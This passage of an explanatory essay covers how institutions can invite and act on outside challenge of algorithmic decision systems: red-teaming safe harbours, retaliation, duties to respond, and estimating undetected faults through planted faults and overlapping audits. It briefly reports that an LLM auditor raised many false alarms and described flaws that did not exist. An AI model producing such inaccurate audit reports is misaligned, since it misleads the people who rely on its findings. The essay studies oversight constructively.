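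Challengers can at least negotiate the right to describe what they had to leave out. METR and both of OpenAI's assessors in the table have some version of this right, and the statisticians who refused Ofqual's confidentiality agreement wanted a similar freedom. METR also tries to mark conclusions that depend on private evidence. It did so in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for which it had seen five passages missing from the public version of an earlier risk report. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority will read them even if the public cannot.

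### Protection from retaliation

Invited assessors can lose access after an unwelcome report, and people who test a system without an invitation can lose their accounts or be sued. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data that volunteers had collected through their browsers. Facebook cited privacy, but whatever its motive, the company under study could interrupt the research.

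Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for AI researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for the testing. The second promise matters because an automatic filter can mistake someone checking whether a chatbot will help with a crime for someone who wants that help. To keep criminals from claiming protection, universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers beforehand, or companies could offer a proper appeal after a suspension. However, whoever does the vetting can exclude researchers they find inconvenient.

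*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports on more than security bugs, and a shared centre that passes each report to every developer it may affect. Such a centre would also suit decision systems. If twenty lenders buy the same credit model, a tester who finds a fault at one currently has no easy way to warn the others.

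The US government and some companies have adopted some protections for outside researchers. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main computer crime law, but how the policy applies to testing for bias is less clear. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that researchers who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination using fake job-seekers would not commit a computer crime merely by breaking the sites' terms, though the sites could still close their accounts. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on AI trustworthiness from a copyright rule, reasoning that many of the obstacles to that research came from outside the rule. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published a safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt.

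Since October 2025, EU rules have let approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but not from benefits agencies or credit scorers. Outsiders who test a live benefits system by submitting invented claims may also be committing fraud, so a promise to keep their accounts open would not be enough. The agency would have to authorise the test or provide a copy of the model that cannot issue payments.

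Employees need protection too, because they often know where to look for problems. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report serious risks, but not independent researchers. Apollo Research described terms under which its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an OpenAI employee who contacts them and is not on an approved list (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Someone who wanted to raise a concern in confidence would probably hesitate. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders see what they are missing, and objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

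### Inside access and outside freedom

People who work inside an organisation for months may come to see its problems the way its staff do. This has happened to bank examiners, Anthropic's model for embedded evaluators, even though they have legal powers and a public employer. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found the Bank's supervisors too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Rotating assessors might help, but each new team would have to learn the system.

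Organisations can give one challenger deep access and another complete freedom, instead of looking for one who has both. A regulator could appoint an auditor to read the benefits office's case files. The auditor would have to keep claimants' details private but could disclose how the office defines fraud. Claimants' advisers could separately test a copy of the model on invented claims and publish whatever they found. Each would probably find only part of a fault alone. For example, the advisers might show that irregular earnings raise the score, and the auditor could then check whether investigators had applied the rules correctly.

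The advisers could also send tests for the office to run on its confidential records, as journalists did with Amsterdam's Smart Check. The journalists could do this without working for the city government or needing its permission to publish. But they had to trust officials to run the tests correctly, which an independent auditor could have checked.

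## What makes an institution act on a challenge, and how can it test its process?

Suppose claimants' advisers and an auditor together establish that the benefits office's investigators misread the rules on irregular earnings. This exposes a hidden assumption, but the model will keep flagging the same people until someone at the office acts. The office can make action more likely by deciding in advance who receives such a report, who must answer it and by when, and who can switch the model off.

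### From report to redesign

If the report goes to the data scientists, they may test the model against past findings, see good figures and reply that nothing is wrong. It should go to someone who can decide what the rules mean, such as the office's legal adviser, and who does not work for the head of the team that built the model. For faults that affect several organisations, Majumdar and colleagues describe a reporting centre where each organisation subscribes to relevant tags, such as the name of a model it uses, and receives every report with those tags.

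The office might promise an answer within 30 days, but in an average month it needlessly investigates about 71 people. A named official should therefore decide within a day or two whether to pause the model, either entirely or only for claims with irregular earnings, while the legal adviser looks into the matter.

Say the adviser rereads 60 old files and concludes that 21 of the recorded errors were not errors. The office then has to correct its labels and retrain the model. It must also teach investigators the right reading, or they will keep producing bad labels. And it should reopen the old cases, because some of those people may have repaid money they never owed.

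Majumdar and colleagues recommend that organisations track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and verify that the fix has not caused a new one. Amsterdam's experience shows why the last step matters. Its correction for Smart Check's bias worked on past cases but not on new ones.

### Where findings get lost

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who test generative AI or do closely related work. Eleven described testing that began only after engineers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive rework and a late launch. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the team should let the engineers defending the system win. Another tester's team broke into an AI weather service and paused its sensors. The weakness lay in the system's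 basic design and the engineers could not fix it, so furious managers ordered the team to stop.

Testers never raise some faults because their brief is too narrow. One social media company divided a list of keywords among four testers, whose discussions did not go beyond the list. Testers who worked closely with developers also tended to look for bugs in the parts of the training they already knew about. A tester at an online retailer said regulators were unlikely to single her company out, so on safety "we'll aim to be the second least" compliant. A company with that attitude has little reason to fix a fault that regulators would not notice.

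Many testers had too little standing to insist on a change. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another team consisted of four part-time interns.

These interviews show how organisations lose findings, but not how often. Ren and colleagues found some of their interviewees through other interviewees, more than half of the testers had less than a year's experience, and most of the accounts come from testers. The interviews also concern generative AI, not systems that decide on benefits. Still, any agency with a launch date will feel some pressure not to reopen a finished product.

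### What would help

One remedy is to invite challenge before the office signs a contract with a supplier, when it can still drop the idea easily. Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development, partly for this reason. Their interviews support the diagnosis, but they did not compare organisations that tested early with others that tested late, so the case for early challenge rests on argument. Early challengers also have no results to examine, so they can miss problems such as the bias in Amsterdam's pilot, which nobody predicted. The office therefore also needs a later chance to stop, such as a contract that lets it leave cheaply after a trial.

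A duty to respond would prevent the office from ignoring a report. Abiri proposes short, published deadlines and an obligation to answer every substantial point. A similar duty already exists in England and Wales. When a coroner reports that action could prevent future deaths, the recipient has 56 days to say what it will do, or why it will do nothing. Some recipients miss the deadline, and those that meet it need not agree with the coroner. The example shows that such a duty is workable, but not that it leads to better decisions.

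Abiri also wants a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting changes to the rules. The benefits office could include other objections too:

| Objection | Answer | Change | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators misread the rules on irregular earnings | Accepted | Labels corrected and model retrained | Wrongful flags among the self-employed fell from 20% to 11% |
| The question about rent is confusing | Partly accepted | New wording from June | Due in December |
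| The office should not score every claimant | Rejected by the director, with reasons | None | Director to reconsider in a year |

The register should include rejected objections, or it could become an advertisement. Amsterdam's public entry on Smart Check left them out. Abiri cites the sociologist Lauren Edelman's argument that organisations can win deference by showing off policies and review boards that change little in practice. Recording what changed, and whether the change worked, makes this harder. The case for registers is otherwise mostly theoretical.

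Someone must also have the power to halt the system. Rutger Groot Wassink had that power in Amsterdam, and he stopped Smart Check in the same month that an adviser recommended ending it. One case proves little, but a system that no one person has the power to stop will probably keep running while people discuss it. If the benefits office suspended all investigations of flagged claims for a month, it would miss 12 or 13 serious errors and spare about 71 people a needless investigation. The official could weigh these figures in advance and decide what evidence would justify a pause. Similarly, clinical trials often have an independent committee that can recommend stopping under rules written before the trial begins. The office also needs a rehearsed procedure for working without the model, or the official will be reluctant to halt it.

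There is some evidence for paying and supporting challengers, though it mostly shows the need for these measures. Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered testers no formal psychological support, and the Korean students who attacked chatbots with insults about themselves became measurably more distressed. It is less clear that paying people produces better findings. Fairness is a strong reason to pay claimants for their time, but the fee should not depend on what they conclude.

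A duty to respond to every message could overwhelm the office. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stop internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The office can limit its workload by responding to each distinct argument instead of each message. If 5,000 people send the same text, it can publish one answer. But if 50 claimants separately describe being flagged after an irregular month, the office should count them, because each case is new evidence.

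The person who sorts the reports could also discard the unwelcome ones. To check for this, the office could ask an outsider to review a random sample of 50 dismissed reports. If ten of them had merit, the sorting is too strict.

### Planted faults

An office with all these features still does not know how many faults its challengers miss. It can partly find out by planting faults itself. It might take a copy of the model that cannot affect real claims, make ten harmful changes, such as raising the score of anyone paid on a Thursday, and ask a team to find them. If the team finds six, it detects about 60% of faults of that kind.

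With only ten faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. If the team also finds 12 genuine faults, a detection rate of 60% would imply 20 in total, eight of them still unfound. But the plausible range for the total is about 14 to 38.

Software engineers have used this method for decades. A standard objection, reported in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997), is that planted faults are much easier to find than genuine ones. If so, the 60% is too high and more than eight genuine faults remain.

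Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* on papers with nine deliberately inserted major errors. The average reviewer found fewer than three in the first paper, and training made little difference. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of health research, later examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve the detection of errors. A benefits office that relies on expert readers should not assume that they catch most errors.

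AI can do far better when it knows what sort of fault to look for. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict death or dependency after a stroke. Some underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. GPT-6 Astra could only query the models, and it audited each one three times. It found 23 of the 24 flaws on every attempt and always missed the other, which was the smallest of the reversed effects. A simple script written for the purpose found all 24.

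Liu and Yang also included eight models with no planted flaw to measure how often the auditor raised false alarms. It reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of these clean models. Across all the audits, 60% of the reports that the researchers could check failed their test. Most of the failed reports described a real effect in the model that was too small to pass, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find. A benefits office using such an auditor would need a program to check each report before a person spent time on it, although the auditor nearly always listed the planted flaw first.

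The instructions to the auditor named the three kinds of problem, so the study does not show whether the auditor would have found a fourth. The benefits office could plant a mistake that is closer to a hidden assumption. It could copy 100 case files, change ten so that the investigator's finding contradicts the regulations, and ask a team to audit the model and its data without mentioning the findings. If the team never opens the files, it will miss all ten, and the office will learn that its reviewers take the labels for granted. The office would still have to think of the mistake before planting it, as Anthropic did in its auditing exercise.

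The same approach can test what happens after someone reports a fault. The office could warn staff that it will run tests, then send ten valid reports through the ordinary complaints channel over several months. Suppose seven reach someone with the authority to act, who deals properly with four. If challengers detect 60% of faults and the office acts on 40% of what they report, only 24% of faults lead to a change. Fixing the complaints channel would then help more than hiring better testers.

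### Comparing two teams

Without planting anything, the office can also estimate what two red teams have missed from the overlap between their lists, much as biologists count fish. Suppose team A finds 20 faults, team B finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams know of 25 (20 + 15 − 10), which leaves about five.

Suppose there are 20 more faults that neither team can see because both trust the investigators' past findings. The true total is then 50, and 25 faults remain instead of five. But the two lists are the same as before, so the estimate is still 30. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, found the same weakness when using overlapping logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions went unrecorded. The estimate could be badly wrong, and nothing in the output would show it.

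The estimate can be too low even if both teams could in principle find every fault, because easy faults increase the overlap and make the teams look more thorough than they are. For example, a system might have 50 faults, of which 10 are easy to find and 40 are hard. Each team finds all the easy ones and, working independently, a quarter of the hard ones, for a total of 20. On average, the lists will share the 10 easy faults and 2.5 hard ones, an overlap of 12.5. The formula then gives 20 × 20 / 12.5 = 32 faults, which is 18 too few.

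Briand and colleagues tested estimates of this kind on software requirements documents whose defects were already known. Professionals at a NASA centre had inspected the documents separately, so the researchers could try every combination of inspectors. The estimates were usually too low. No method they tried was accurate enough to rely on with fewer than four inspectors, but the best methods had a typical error of 5% to 16% with four or five. Two teams are therefore too few for a precise estimate, although a small overlap between their findings is still a useful warning that much remains to be found.

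Adding more teams does not help if they all make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had programmers work separately to write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because the programmers had run into the same difficulties.

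This old result matters again because, as Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) points out, AI has made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. Running an AI auditor many times is just as cheap, but the runs can all miss the same flaws. In Liu and Yang's study, any two runs across the 24 models would each have found the same 23 planted flaws. The formula would then give 23 × 23 / 23 = 23, implying that no flaws were left to find.

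The benefits office would learn more from teams that work from different evidence. One team could attack the model while another compares case files with the regulations. Claimants' advisers could then look for faults that both teams missed. If the estimate is that five faults remain and the advisers find eight new ones, the estimate was too low, and the office should look at what the earlier teams had in common.

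Very different teams can instead make the estimate too high. If the lists of 20 and 15 had only two faults in common, the formula would estimate 150 faults in total. There might be that many, or the teams might have looked in different places. The office may therefore have to choose between a neat estimate from similar teams and a wider search by different ones. The wider search is usually more useful, because it finds faults that the office can fix.

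### Disputes about purpose

These tests work only if people agree on what counts as a fault. Suppose the office has a list of 25 known faults, and a claimants' group adds the objection that the office should not score every claimant. If the office fixes the 25 faults and rejects the objection, it could announce that it has resolved 96% of the problems people raised. That figure gives the objection the same weight as each of the faults, although accepting it would have meant withdrawing the model, which would have made the 25 faults irrelevant.

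The office cannot plant a disputed purpose in the model either, because there is no answer sheet for whether a team was right to object. It also cannot use the overlap between two teams' lists to estimate how many objections both missed. If both teams think fraud checks are worth almost any inconvenience, they will agree with each other and raise no objection.

The office can still test whether it gave the objection a proper hearing. Someone with the authority to withdraw the model should have considered the objection and published reasons. The office could ask the people who objected, and others who support the model, whether those reasons address the group's actual argument. An answer that cites the model's accuracy would fail, because the group did not say the model was inaccurate.

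The office could also say what would change its mind. For example, it might promise to withdraw the model if the new rent question prevents more than half of the 300 errors. The claimants' group could then check the figure in a year.
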